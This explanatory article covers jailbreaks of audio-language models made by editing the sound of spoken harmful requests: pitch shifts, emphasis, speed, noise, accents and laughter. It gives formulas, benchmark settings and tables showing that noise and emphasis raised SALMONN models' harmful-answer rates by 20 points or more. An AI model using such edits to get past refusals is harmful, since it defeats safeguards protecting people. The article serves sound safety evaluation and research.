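# Audio edits and jailbreaks of audio-language models: how tone, emphasis and background noise affect refusals

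## How audio-language models receive and refuse spoken requests

A large audio-language model is a language model that accepts sound, usually speech, as input and answers in text or speech. Developers train these models, like text chatbots, to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. But the same request can be spoken in a high or low voice, with one word louder than the rest, or over crowd noise, and some models refuse it in one form and answer it in another. Research on audio edits and jailbreaks measures how often this happens and in which models. The effect depends largely on whether tone and noise reach the part of the system that generates the answer, which varies with the model's design.

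### From waveform to answer

A digital recording is a long list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme in which an audio encoder converts this list into a much shorter sequence of vectors, each summarising a short stretch of sound. An adapter then converts the vectors into the format the language model normally uses for text input. The language model processes these vectors together with any typed text and produces its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, adding each new token to its input before producing the next.

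Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes how one current model processes speech. The system resamples a recording to 16,000 numbers per second and turns it into a mel-spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder condenses this table sixteenfold into vectors that each cover about 160 milliseconds. A four-second question therefore starts as 64,000 numbers, becomes about 400 columns and reaches the language model as 25 vectors. A component called the Thinker writes the answer as text, and another called the Talker produces the speech.

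No step in this chain transcribes the question. A vector that covers 160 milliseconds of audio can encode the voice's pitch and background hiss as well as the syllable. How much of that information remains depends on how the encoder was trained. Qwen's encoder was trained on 40 million hours of audio paired with text, which presumably favours information about the words without removing the rest.

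The adapter is often the smallest part. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes two popular kinds: a small neural network that resizes the encoder's vectors, and a Q-Former, which uses a fixed set of learned queries to extract a summary from them. Builders often freeze both the encoder and the language model and train only the adapter to connect them. The language model then answers speech with the same weights it learned from text.

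### Cascaded and end-to-end designs

In a cascaded system, by contrast, a speech recogniser writes a transcript, a language model receives only the transcript, and a speech synthesiser may read the answer aloud. Arora and colleagues call this a strong baseline for many tasks, but they say that errors accumulate from stage to stage, the stages add delay, and the transcript omits the speaker's emotional state and prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech). They give the example of sarcasm, where the melody can reverse the meaning of the words.

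In a cascaded system, the language model receives only the recogniser's transcript, so an audio edit can affect refusals only by changing that transcript. If someone raises the pitch of a recording and the recogniser still writes the same sentence, the language model receives the same input, and its answer can differ only because such models usually pick their words with some randomness. An end-to-end model feeds a representation of the sound itself to the language model, so the same edit can alter the input even when every word stays clear.

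Real systems mix the two designs. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a single neural network that processes text, images and sound, but OpenAI also ran a moderation classifier on transcripts of users' speech. An edit could change the sound that reaches such a model without changing the transcript that the classifier checks. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) examines five models, including DeSTA2.5, which gives its language model both a transcript and a representation of the sound.

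End-to-end models also differ in how they represent sound. Continuous features are vectors whose values can shift by any small amount, so a slightly higher voice can yield slightly different vectors. Discrete audio tokens come from vector quantisation, in which the system compares each stretch of sound with a learned codebook and passes on only the number of the matching entry. A small change in the sound then either leaves the token unchanged or replaces it with another. *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (2024) names HuBERT and EnCodec as two common sources of such tokens. HuBERT's clusters resemble phonemes, while EnCodec is a neural network that compresses audio so that a decoder can reconstruct it.

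Discrete tokens can preserve tone. Arora and colleagues explain that phonetic tokens like HuBERT's reduce information about the speaker, while codec tokens like EnCodec's preserve acoustic detail. Some systems also merge identical neighbouring tokens, which discards each sound's duration. Of the models that recur in the experiments, *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) classes SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni as using continuous features, and SpeechGPT, Spirit LM and GLM-4-Voice as using discrete tokens.

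### Refusal training and its transfer to speech

A language model trained only to predict text does not consistently refuse requests. Developers then train it on example instructions with suitable answers and on comparisons between better and worse answers. For a harmful request, the suitable answer is a refusal. The resulting refusals are quite uniform. All 300 that Foo and Lee collected from Qwen2.5-Omni, an earlier model in the Qwen series, began with "I'm".

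Nearly all refusal training happens in text, partly because developers usually add the audio parts to a text model that has already learned to refuse. Many collections of written harmful requests also exist, whereas spoken ones have to be recorded or synthesised. When Microsoft added audio safety training to its Phi-4-Multimodal model, it ran its text safety data through a speech synthesiser, according to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025). The recordings contained only voices, so that training included no examples of a harmful request spoken over machinery or a crowd.

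OpenAI also tested GPT-4o with synthesised speech and found that refusals carried over well from text to audio. It cautioned that synthetic recordings may not capture variation in intonation, background noise or cross-talk, any of which could change the model's behaviour in practice. Several of the edits that researchers later tried altered these same features.

Refusals learned from text should carry over to speech to some extent, because training methods for the audio parts commonly push a spoken sentence and its transcript towards the same response or similar internal vectors. If a spoken request ends up close enough to its written form, the refusal learned for the text should apply to it too. Consistent with this, Foo and Lee's experiments link the models' tendency to refuse mainly to the inherited text model. But a recording that differs from the training speech may end up further from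 its written form, making the refusal less likely to carry over.

Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, say the inherited refusals are fragile because no audio-specific safety data reinforced them. When they trained audio models further on harmless recordings, the models gave harmful answers to a larger share of harmful requests, rising in the worst case from 4.62% to 87.12%. Harmless extra training also weakens refusals in text-only models, so this result is stronger evidence that the refusals are fragile than that the lack of audio safety data is the cause.

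Whether spoken or written requests draw more harmful answers depends on the model. Peng and colleagues put 246 plainly worded harmful requests to twelve models. On average, the models gave harmful answers to 17.0% of the written requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones. LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 gave more harmful answers to speech, but SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave markedly more to text. Peng and colleagues think this is probably because SpeechGPT and Spirit LM handle audio poorly in general, and a model that cannot make out a question will seldom give a harmful answer to it.

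Other studies disagree on whether models comply more with harmful speech or harmful text. The paper introducing *SARSteer* (2025), a defence for audio models, cites earlier findings that these models comply far more readily with speech. In *Audio Jailbreak* (2025), a benchmark that includes spoken versions of text jailbreaks, Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, LLaMA-Omni and GPT-4o behaved much the same in both forms, though GPT-4o was stricter with audio. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports small differences in opposite directions: Phi-4 gave more toxic replies to audio, and Qwen2 gave more toxic replies to text. Partial transfer should therefore be measured separately for each model. These comparisons also don't show how models respond when only the sound of a spoken request changes.

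### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce a harmful answer despite its training to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, write it as an average over *n* requests:

attack success rate = (E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) / n

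Here Eᵢ is 1 if a judge (a person or, far more often, another model) labels the answer to request *i* as unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a tester plays ten harmful requests to a model, once each. The model refuses six, gives harmful answers to two, and misunderstands the other two. The attack success rate is 20% and the refusal rate is 60%, because the confused replies count as neither harmful answers nor refusals. The tester then raises the pitch of all ten recordings. The model now gives a harmful answer to one request it had refused, and refuses one it had answered harmfully. The attack success rate is still 20% because these two changes cancel out, so comparing only the rates would miss them.

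The attack success rate also depends on how answers are judged. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted grades of 4 and 5 as successes. Roh and colleagues used a classifier that labels each answer harmful or harmless. A borderline answer may count as a success under one rule but not the other, so comparing edited and unedited recordings within one study is safer than comparing rates across studies. A low rate also doesn't show that a model is useful, since a model that refuses every request or understands none of them would score zero.

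### Edited sound, changed words and optimised perturbations

The attacker considered here has what security researchers call black-box access. They can submit audio to a model and receive its replies, but cannot see its weights, internal activations or gradients (the quantities that show how the output would respond to small changes in the input). Ordinary users of voice assistants have the same access, and they need no special skill to change how a recording sounds. Common software can shift its pitch, and recording on a busy street adds noise. The term "black-box access" does not specify how many attempts the attacker gets, which varies greatly between experiments.

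Three ways of altering a spoken request are easy to confuse:

- **Changing the words** means rewriting the request, for instance by placing it inside a story, and then speaking the new text. This is a text jailbreak read aloud, and an accurate transcript would reveal it.
- **Editing the sound of the same words** means applying a standard change to the recording, such as a shift in pitch, loudness or speed, added noise or a different voice. The person applying it does not fit the change to any particular model.
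- **Computing an optimised perturbation** means searching for a sound that changes a model's output. The result may be faint noise that has no meaning to a listener.

The subject here is audio edits, meaning changes to the sound of the same words. Feng and colleagues similarly distinguish standard audio processing from signals optimised against a target model. They class accent, emotion, age and gender separately, as features of how a person speaks. Some studies in that class also translate the request into another language, which is more than an audio edit because it changes the words.

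Some optimised attacks use only a model's replies, so the type of access does not distinguish them from ordinary edits. The most successful attack in Peng and colleagues' benchmark reached an average success rate of 96.2% in a black-box version that also revised the wording of the requests. That figure does not show how effective a pitch shift or background noise can be. The distinction is harder to draw when someone tries many ordinary edits and keeps whichever one works, because each recording is a standard edit but the choice among them depends on the model's answers.

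Interest in audio edits grew out of work on text and images. Researchers already knew that reordering, emphasising or repeating parts of a written prompt could make a language model more likely to answer a harmful request, and that blurring an image or adding noise or lettering to it could change the answers of models that accept pictures. In *Tune In, Act Up* (January 2025), Xiao, Cheng and colleagues changed the tone, emphasis, intonation, speed, background noise and accent of spoken harmful requests to audio-language models. The edits had little effect on some models but made others give harmful answers far more often.

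## What each edit changes in the sound

Xiao and colleagues edited their recordings with a small software toolbox, which the same group enlarged later that year. For *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) converted 4,700 written requests to speech with Google's text-to-speech software, then applied 20 settings, covering seven kinds of edit, to every recording. This produced 94,000 edited recordings.

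| Edit | Settings | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | −8, −4, +4 or +8 semitones | Pitch of the whole recording | Words, duration, melody |
| Intonation | Steps of 2, 3 or 4 semitones | Pitch, rising from one segment to the next | Words, duration |
| Speed | 0.5 or 1.5 times normal | Duration | Words, pitch |
| Emphasis | Amplitude times 2, 5 or 10 | Loudness of one stretch | Words, pitch, timing |
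| Noise | Crowd, machine or white noise | A second sound joins the speech | Words, voice, timing |
| Accent | Three celebrity voices | The speaker's voice and manner of speaking | Words |
| Emotion | Laugh or scream | Vocal expression, possibly the voice too | Words |

The first five edits apply arithmetic to the recording. Accent and emotion edits use neural networks that generate speech, so it is harder to control what changes. In the formulas below, x(t) is the original sound wave at time t and x′(t) is the edited one.

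### Tone and intonation

"Tone" here means pitch. The edit does not make a speaker ruder, friendlier or more urgent, as the phrase "tone of voice" might suggest. It moves the same delivery up or down by a number of semitones, the twelve equal steps that make up an octave. Going up an octave doubles a frequency, so a shift of Δp semitones turns a frequency f into

f′ = f × 2^(Δp/12)

A pitch of 120 Hz (120 vibrations per second) is typical for a man's voice. A shift of +4 semitones raises it to about 151 Hz, and +8 raises it to about 190 Hz, close to a typical woman's pitch. A shift of −4 lowers it to 95 Hz, and −8 lowers it to 76 Hz, deeper than most people speak.

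A basic pitch shifter applies this formula to every frequency in the recording, including the formants, which are resonances of the throat and mouth whose positions listeners use to tell vowels apart. When a person speaks at a higher pitch, the formants stay roughly in place because the mouth is still the same size. The software moves them, so a formant at 500 Hz ends up near 794 Hz at +8 semitones. Large upward shifts therefore sound like a cartoon chipmunk, and the vowels can be harder to recognise. Some programs correct for this, but the pitch command in SoX, the free audio program that Cheng and colleagues used, does not.

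For the intonation edit, the software cuts the recording into segments of equal duration and raises the pitch of each one by more than the last. The largest setting shifts four segments by 0, 4, 8 and 12 semitones. At that setting, a 120 Hz voice stays at its normal pitch for the first quarter of the recording, then rises to about 151, 190 and 240 Hz. A listener hears the voice climb in steps, with the speaker's natural changes in pitch kept within each step.

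Cheng and colleagues describe the result as a naturalistic imitation of human intonation, which seems generous. People usually glide between pitches and raise their pitch on particular words, whereas this edit applies the same series of pitch steps to every sentence and can change pitch in the middle of a word.

### Speed

Xiao and colleagues give the speed edit as

x′(t) = x(β × t), with β equal to 0.5 or 1.5

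and state that it keeps the pitch. The formula does not do that. It describes resampling, which has the same effect as playing a vinyl record too fast or too slowly. With β at 1.5, a three-second recording ends after two seconds, and every vibration also takes two thirds of its former time. A 120 Hz voice therefore rises to 180 Hz, about seven semitones. With β at 0.5 it drops a full octave to 60 Hz. If the recordings followed the formula, nobody could tell whether a change in a model's answers came from the speed or the pitch.

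Time-stretching changes only the duration of a recording. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices, each long enough to hold several vibrations, and moves them closer together or further apart. The vibrations within each slice keep their original frequency. *Audio Jailbreak* uses a version called a phase vocoder, which works on the frequencies in each slice and adjusts their timing so that the waves line up where slices overlap.

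Cheng and colleagues repeat the x(βt) formula, but the command they ran was SoX's "tempo", which is a time-stretch. Their recordings probably kept the original pitch, then, and the printed formula is wrong. The first paper doesn't name the software used for this edit, but the same group wrote both papers, so it was probably a time-stretch there too.

Speech sounds drawn out at half speed and brisk at 1.5 times normal speed. A four-second question lasts eight seconds at the slow setting and about 2.7 seconds at the fast one. In Qwen3.5-Omni, slowing the question would increase the number of vectors for the same words from 25 to 50, and speeding it up would reduce the number to about 17.

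Time-stretching and resampling together make a pitch shift. To raise a voice by four semitones, a program can stretch the recording to 1.26 times its length and then resample it back to the original duration, which multiplies every frequency by 1.26.

### Emphasis and clipping

The emphasis edit multiplies the wave by a constant over one stretch of the recording:

x′(t) = k × x(t), with k equal to 2, 5 or 10

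Multiplying the amplitude of a stretch of audio by k raises its level by 20 × log₁₀(k) decibels, so factors of 2, 5 and 10 add about 6, 14 and 20 decibels. People tend to hear a 10-decibel increase as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the largest factor makes the stretch sound about four times as loud.

The two papers differ on which part of the recording is made louder. Xiao and colleagues describe raising the volume of particular segments, such as verbs and question words. In the later paper, the edit typically raises the volume of the first second of the recording, whatever words fall there. The two versions overlap because a request often opens with its main verb or a question word, but the later one also raises everything else in that first second and stops at a fixed time instead of a word boundary.

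When people stress a word, they usually say it louder, lengthen it and change its pitch. The toolbox's emphasis edit doesn't change the word's length or pitch, so it may sound as if someone changed the volume mid-sentence rather than as if the speaker stressed the word.

Large factors can also distort the sound. Ordinary audio files have a maximum value, usually written as 1. If the loudest point in a stretch is 0.3, doubling it gives 0.6, which fits, but multiplying it by 5 gives 1.5, which the file stores as 1. This flattens the top of the wave. The flattening, called clipping, adds frequencies that the voice did not contain, which a listener hears as a harsh buzz or crackle. At a factor of 10, any stretch that peaks above 0.1 will clip, and speech recordings commonly peak well above that.

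A program can avoid clipping by turning down the whole file after the edit, which keeps the emphasised stretch within the file's maximum level but makes the rest much quieter. Cheng and colleagues write that the edit leaves the overall structure of the audio undistorted, but they give no peak levels and do not mention clipping or any correction for it. An effect that appears at factors of 5 or 10 could therefore come from distortion as well as from loudness.

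*Audio Jailbreak* includes a related edit that multiplies the whole recording by one factor. This changes the volume but doesn't emphasise any word, because the ratio between loud and quiet words stays the same.

### Noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

Noise injection adds a second recording, n(t), to the speech:

x′(t) = x(t) + γ × n(t)

The factor γ sets how loud the noise is. Its value means little by itself, because the noise recording may have been loud or quiet to begin with. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the two sounds as they appear in the mixture. The power of a sound is the average of its squared values, so multiplying the noise by γ multiplies its power by γ². If the speech has power Pₓ and the original noise has power Pₙ, then

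signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(Pₓ / (γ² × Pₙ)) decibels

If the speech has power 0.01, the noise has power 0.0025 and γ is 0.2, the scaled noise has power 0.2² × 0.0025 = 0.0001. The speech is then 100 times as powerful as the noise, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, and the words are easy to follow. If γ is 2, the noise has the same power as the speech and the ratio is 0 decibels, and at higher values of γ the ratio is negative because the noise is stronger than the speech.

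Xiao and colleagues give no value for γ or for the ratio, so readers cannot tell how noisy the recordings were. Cheng and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of −30 decibels. Taken literally, that would make the noise 1,000 times as powerful as the speech and bury the words. They probably mean that the noise was 30 decibels quieter than the speech, a ratio of +30. Their results fit this reading better, because BLSP, an open model in their tests, gave harmful answers about as often with the noise as without it, which would be strange if the noise had drowned out the requests. If so, the noise was faint, far quieter than the crowd around someone talking on a busy street, and the experiment shows little about loud surroundings.

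Two recordings with the same signal-to-noise ratio can differ in how easy they are to understand, depending on the type of noise. White noise spreads its power evenly over all frequencies and sounds like a hiss. Machine noise comes from mechanical and electronic equipment. Crowd noise consists of other people talking, so it occupies the same frequencies as the request and may contain recognisable words.

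The added sounds in *Audio Jailbreak* are rain, crying, a horn and music. Its formula has no scaling factor γ, so the loudness of the added sound relative to the speech depends on how loud the two recordings were. Another edit in that benchmark adds a steady tone outside the range of human hearing, below 20 Hz or above 20,000 Hz. Some systems should never receive the high tone, because audio stored at 16,000 samples per second can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz, and a system that properly resamples its input to that rate filters out everything higher.

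### Accent and emotion

These two edits have no simple formula. For accent, Xiao and colleagues used voice conversion, in which a neural network re-creates a recording in another voice while trying to keep the words. They labelled the three results "Black", "White" and "Asian", which are racial categories that each include people with many accents. The later paper uses the voices of Kanye West, Donald Trump and Lucy Liu and calls the edit "celebrity accent".

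An accent usually means a way of pronouncing words that a group of speakers shares. Imitating one famous person also changes pitch, rhythm and timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices at the same pitch). A change in a model's answers could come from any of these differences. Studies that vary the speaker's voice more systematically are better suited to questions about accent.

The "emotion" edit covers only laughing and screaming. Cheng and colleagues added these with Dia-1.6B, a model that generates spoken dialogue from a transcript. It is unclear from their description whether the model inserted a laugh or scream into the existing recording or spoke the whole request again, which would also change the voice and timing. Either way, the edit does not test the same sentence spoken in a sad or angry voice, which is what most people would expect from the label.

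### Whether the words stay intelligible

All seven edits are supposed to leave the words unchanged, but Feng and colleagues claim only that standard audio processing "usually" preserves them. When an edit garbles the words, it can make a model seem safer than it is. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 40 of 100 spoken requests. An edit then garbles a random half of the recordings, and the model responds to those by asking the speaker to repeat the question or by answering a different one. The attack success rate falls to about 20%, even though the model treats every request it understands exactly as before.

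This may have happened in the published results. On the more openly harmful requests in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, the attack success rate against SpeechGPT fell from 14.1% to 0.5% when the pitch rose by eight semitones. The rate alone cannot show whether the model refused more reliably or the edit made the words unintelligible. A rise in attack success is harder to explain by lost words, but partial garbling could still cause one by hiding the word that would have prompted a refusal while leaving the rest clear.

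The easiest way to check whether the words are still recognisable after an edit is to run the edited recordings through a speech recogniser and compare the transcripts with the original text. The word error rate is the number of words the recogniser replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words in the original. One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word request give a rate of 20%. The rate weights all words equally, so losing "the" raises it as much as losing the noun on which the request depends. A good recogniser may also pick up words that the tested model cannot. To check for this, researchers could ask the tested model to repeat the words, or apply the same edit to harmless questions and see whether its answers remain correct.

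Human listeners can judge whether an edit preserved the meaning, but only if they don't already know the text, because knowing a sentence makes it easier to hear. Listening takes time, but a random sample from each setting would be enough to find the settings that make speech unintelligible.

*Audio Jailbreak* combines both kinds of check. It applied each edit at increasing strength, transcribed the results, and used a language-model score called GPTScore to measure how closely each transcript matched the original meaning. Human evaluators then identified which recordings still had that meaning. The lowest acceptable score determined how strong each edit could be. This limit excludes settings that generally ruin speech, but an individual recording within it could still be unclear.

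Xiao and colleagues report no such check, and the comparison table in *Audio Jailbreak* lists their study as having no constraint on meaning. Cheng and colleagues write that their intonation edit preserves intelligibility, but they report no transcription or listening test. Their three volunteers judged whether models' answers to unedited recordings were harmful, which tests the automated judge, not the edited sound.

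Transcribing the 94,000 edited recordings would have added little to the benchmark's total of about 9,216 hours of GPU time. If the recordings average four seconds, they last about 104 hours in total, and modern speech recognisers work faster than real time.

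## Experiments that apply one edit at a time

The simplest way to test an audio edit is to play each harmful request to a model twice, once unedited and once with a single edit, and compare the attack success rates. Xiao and colleagues did this in January 2025 with 18 edit settings and five open models. Cheng and colleagues published an enlarged study later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It covered 20 settings and eight open models, plus a smaller test of commercial ones. In both studies, noise and emphasis made the SALMONN models give harmful answers far more often, while most other models changed little or gave fewer harmful answers. Some results, particularly for speed, reversed between the studies.

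### Two versions of one study

The January study used the 520 requests of AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests first written for text chatbots. Google's text-to-speech software converted them to speech. Each recording came with a typed instruction to answer in detail and at length. Each model answered every recording once, and Llama Guard 3, a Meta language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, classified the answer.

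The five models were SpeechGPT, Qwen2-Audio, SALMONN-7B, SALMONN-13B, and BLSP, which connects a frozen speech encoder to a language model through a small adapter. The two SALMONN models have about 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The enlarged study added VITA-1.5, which handles speech and images, MiniCPM-o-2.6, a compact model that accepts several kinds of input, and R1-AQA, whose developers used reinforcement learning to improve its answers to questions about audio. All eight date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results apply to an older generation of models.

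For the enlarged study, Cheng and colleagues drew 4,700 requests from four collections. They list 2,000 from RedTeam-2K, 1,680 from MM-SafetyBench, 500 from SafeBench and 250 from AdvBench, which add up to only 4,430. The January study used 520 requests from AdvBench, and that figure would bring the total to exactly 4,700. The "250" is therefore probably a misprint, and the larger set probably contains every request from the smaller one.

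GPT-4o and human reviewers sorted the requests by how threatening they were, classing 2,497 as explicit (openly harmful) and 2,203 as implicit (less obviously harmful). Llama Guard 3 again judged the answers, but an answer now also had to be longer than 50 words to count as a success. Cheng and colleagues added this rule to exclude brief acknowledgements. They do not mention a typed instruction like the one in the January study.

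### Tone, emphasis and noise on explicit requests

The table shows each open model's attack success rate (%) on the 2,497 unedited explicit requests and the change in percentage points after each edit.

| Model | Unedited | Tone: −8 / −4 / +4 / +8 semitones | Emphasis: ×2 / ×5 / ×10 | Noise: crowd / machine / white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5 | −3.1 / +1.5 / −0.4 / −2.4 | +1.5 / +0.5 / +0.6 | +0.8 / +0.7 / −0.2 |
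| SALMONN-7B | 31.4 | +2.8 / +1.0 / +3.6 / +8.8 | +14.4 / +21.3 / +21.4 | +16.1 / +20.3 / +7.0 |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3 | +11.5 / +6.0 / +17.6 / +24.1 | +16.1 / +20.5 / +19.9 | +27.6 / +28.6 / +22.3 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2 | −0.2 / +0.5 / −0.3 / +7.9 | −1.1 / −0.7 / +1.0 | +1.9 / −1.1 / −4.3 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8 | −5.1 / −2.6 / −5.1 / −3.2 | −1.6 / −4.3 / −4.0 | −7.7 / −6.1 / −4.6 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1 | −3.9 / −0.3 / −5.6 / −13.6 | −0.3 / −0.8 / −5.0 | −6.5 / −5.5 / −0.4 |
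| R1-AQA | 12.6 | +0.5 / −0.4 / +1.0 / +1.5 | +1.4 / +0.6 / +2.0 | −1.6 / −2.2 / +1.2 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7 | +3.0 / −0.3 / +0.5 / +4.4 | +0.4 / +0.2 / 0 | +4.4 / +0.2 / +0.4 |

SALMONN-13B gave harmful answers to 31.3% of the unedited requests and to between 53.6% and 59.9% of the same requests with noise added. Every tone and emphasis setting also raised its rate of harmful answers. SALMONN-7B was about as sensitive to emphasis, less sensitive to noise, and much less sensitive to most changes in pitch.

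Some of these edits are mild. Doubling the amplitude of a recording's first second adds only about 6 decibels, yet it raised the two SALMONN rates by 14.4 and 16.1 points. The noise was probably about 30 decibels quieter than the speech. Words should stay clear under both edits, so SALMONN seems to have reacted to the change in sound rather than to missing words. Both papers look for an explanation in the models' internal representations of the recordings.

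The two SALMONN models also differed from each other, so a result for one model size may not hold for another. The intonation edit, which raises the pitch in steps, cut SALMONN-7B's rate from 31.4% to between 3.8% and 6.4% across three settings. The same settings changed SALMONN-13B's rate by −1.0, +4.4 and +11.7 points.

Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers fell under 19 of the 20 edits, and noise lowered it most. Only faster speech raised it, by 1.1 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio, SpeechGPT and BLSP as resilient because most edits did not raise their rates, but a model can be resilient in this narrow sense and still often give harmful answers. BLSP gave them to 47.5% of the explicit requests without any edit, a higher rate than SALMONN-7B reached under any of the four tone settings.

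A change of a few percentage points can also be large relative to a low starting rate. Crowd noise and an eight-semitone rise in pitch each more than doubled VITA-1.5's rate, from 3.7% to 8.1%. For MiniCPM-o-2.6, the same rise in pitch increased the rate by 7.9 points, while adding laughter lowered it by 6.8 points and adding screaming lowered it by 8.1 points.

### How large a change has to be

Even if an edit had no effect, the edited and unedited rates would rarely match exactly. The requests are a sample of the harmful requests someone could make, and a model whose output is partly random can refuse a recording once and answer it the next time. Neither study repeated the unedited test to measure how much the rate varies without an edit.

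Statistics gives a rough guide. If a model gives harmful answers to a share *p* of *n* requests, the standard error of that share (the typical size of the chance variation) is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For the difference between two independent rates near *p*, the standard error is √2 times as large. About 95% of chance differences fall within 1.96 standard errors, so a change needs to exceed roughly

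margin = 1.96 × √(2 × p × (1 − p) / n)

before it stands out from chance. Qwen2-Audio's unedited rate in the January study was 6.4% on 520 requests. Putting p = 0.064 and n = 520 into the formula gives a margin of 3.0 points. In the enlarged study, its rate of 16.8% on 2,497 explicit requests gives 2.1 points. For SALMONN-13B, the margins are 4.3 points in the January study and 2.6 in the enlarged one.

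Only one of Qwen2-Audio's 18 changes in January exceeded the margin of error, a fall of 3.3 points when the pitch dropped by four semitones. The other 17 could all be due to chance. In the enlarged study, 18 of Qwen2-Audio's 20 changes on explicit requests were larger than 2.1 points, and all 18 were falls. SALMONN-13B's increases of 22 to 29 points with noise are at least eight times its margin of error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

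The formula assumes that the edited and unedited tests used different requests. In fact they used the same ones, which can make the comparison more precise, because a request that draws a refusal both times adds nothing to the difference. What matters then is how many requests switched from a refusal or other harmless reply to a harmful answer, or the other way round. If *s* requests switched in total and the net change is small, the margin becomes about

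paired margin = 1.96 × √s / n

The margin of error would be 0.8 points if 100 of the 2,497 requests switched outcome, and 1.8 points if 500 did. Neither paper reports how many requests switched for its single edits, so readers cannot tell how much the pairing improved precision.

Cheng and colleagues colour every change of at least 1 point red or green in their results table. For a model like Qwen2-Audio, a change of exactly 1 point on the explicit requests would be distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 160 requests had switched. The low threshold also matters more because the table is large. Eight open models, 20 edits and two sets of requests make 320 comparisons, and about 16 would exceed even the proper 95% margin if no edit had any effect.

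The 20 changes for each model are also all measured against the same unedited rate. If that rate came out too high by chance, all 20 edits would appear to lower it. For Qwen2-Audio on explicit requests, the unedited rate could plausibly be off by 1.5 points. Its 20 changes average −4.1 points, so such an error could account for part of the fall but probably not all of it. The rest could reflect more refusals or more misunderstood requests.

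### Implicit requests

Every open model gave harmful answers to a smaller share of the 2,203 implicit requests than of the explicit ones. With unedited audio, BLSP's rate was 18.3% for implicit requests and 47.5% for explicit ones, Qwen2-Audio's was 6.8% and 16.8%, and SALMONN-13B's was 12.9% and 31.3%.

The lower attack success rates for implicit requests don't mean that the models refused them more often. A request whose harm is less obvious should be harder to recognise as harmful and refuse. But a model can respond fully to an ambiguous request with ordinary information that Llama Guard 3 labels safe, and that response counts as a failed attack. Refusal rates would show whether the models refused implicit requests more often, but Cheng and colleagues report only attack success rates.

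Edits also had smaller effects on implicit requests. Noise raised SALMONN-13B's rate by 5.0 to 9.2 points and SALMONN-7B's by 4.9 to 5.9. Emphasis added 2.3 to 5.9 points across the two models. The effects were smaller even relative to the lower starting rates. Machine noise multiplied SALMONN-13B's rate by about 1.9 on explicit requests and 1.7 on implicit ones, and raising the pitch by eight semitones multiplied it by about 1.8 and 1.4. If some implicit requests have mostly harmless answers, the judge will often rate a model's answer as safe even when an edit has stopped the model from refusing.

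For the other models, most changes on implicit requests were within about 2 points. Under the 1-point rule, 11 of Qwen2-Audio's 20 changes are large enough to be coloured, but seven of those are smaller than 1.5 points, the margin for the model's unedited rate on this set. The colours alone therefore make the evidence for an effect look stronger than it is.

### Results that changed between the studies

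The January study and the explicit half of the enlarged study both measured the effects of the same edits on the same SALMONN models. The first row below gives unedited rates in per cent, and the other rows give changes in percentage points.

| Edit | SALMONN-7B, 520 requests | SALMONN-7B, 2,497 requests | SALMONN-13B, 520 requests | SALMONN-13B, 2,497 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 31.4 | 14.8 | 31.3 |
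| Machine noise | +28.3 | +20.3 | +44.6 | +28.6 |
| Emphasis ×5 | +32.7 | +21.3 | +28.8 | +20.5 |
| Tone +8 semitones | +7.7 | +8.8 | +28.7 | +24.1 |
| Tone −4 semitones | −4.2 | +1.0 | +36.2 | +6.0 |
| Largest intonation setting | −6.7 | −25.0 | +23.1 | +11.7 |
| Half speed | −6.1 | +13.3 | +25.0 | +16.8 |
| 1.5 times speed | +10.4 | +14.3 | +26.5 | −22.9 |

In both studies, noise and emphasis raised the rates of both SALMONN models at every setting. The two studies probably raised the volume of different words, so the agreement does not depend on exactly which words were louder. The two models also differed in the same way under the intonation edit in both studies.

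The speed results from January conflict with those from the enlarged study. Half-speed speech lowered SALMONN-7B's rate by 6.1 points in January but raised it by 13.3 points in the enlarged study. Fast speech raised SALMONN-13B's rate by 26.5 points in January but lowered it by 22.9 points in the enlarged study. All four changes are too large to be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues give the same figures on the project's website as in the paper. The last result could have a misprinted minus sign, but this is unlikely because fast speech also lowered SALMONN-13B's rate on implicit requests by 8.4 points.

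The studies used different requests, typed text and scoring rules, and any of these differences could have changed the results. The requests alone could explain why the starting rates rose. If the larger explicit set contains all 520 AdvBench requests and SALMONN-7B still gave harmful answers to 9.2% of them, it must have given harmful answers to about 37% of the other 1,977 to reach 31.4% overall. That would happen if the model refuses requests from the other three collections less reliably.

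The requests cannot plausibly explain the reversal for fast speech, so some other difference must have contributed. In January, SALMONN-13B gave harmful answers to about 215 of the 520 AdvBench requests played at 1.5 times normal speed. In the enlarged study, it gave harmful answers to 8.4% of all 2,497 explicit requests in fast speech, or about 210. If it had behaved as before on the AdvBench requests, those alone would have produced slightly more harmful answers than the whole set did. This calculation assumes that the reviewers classed all 520 as explicit, which is likely because the requests are so openly harmful.

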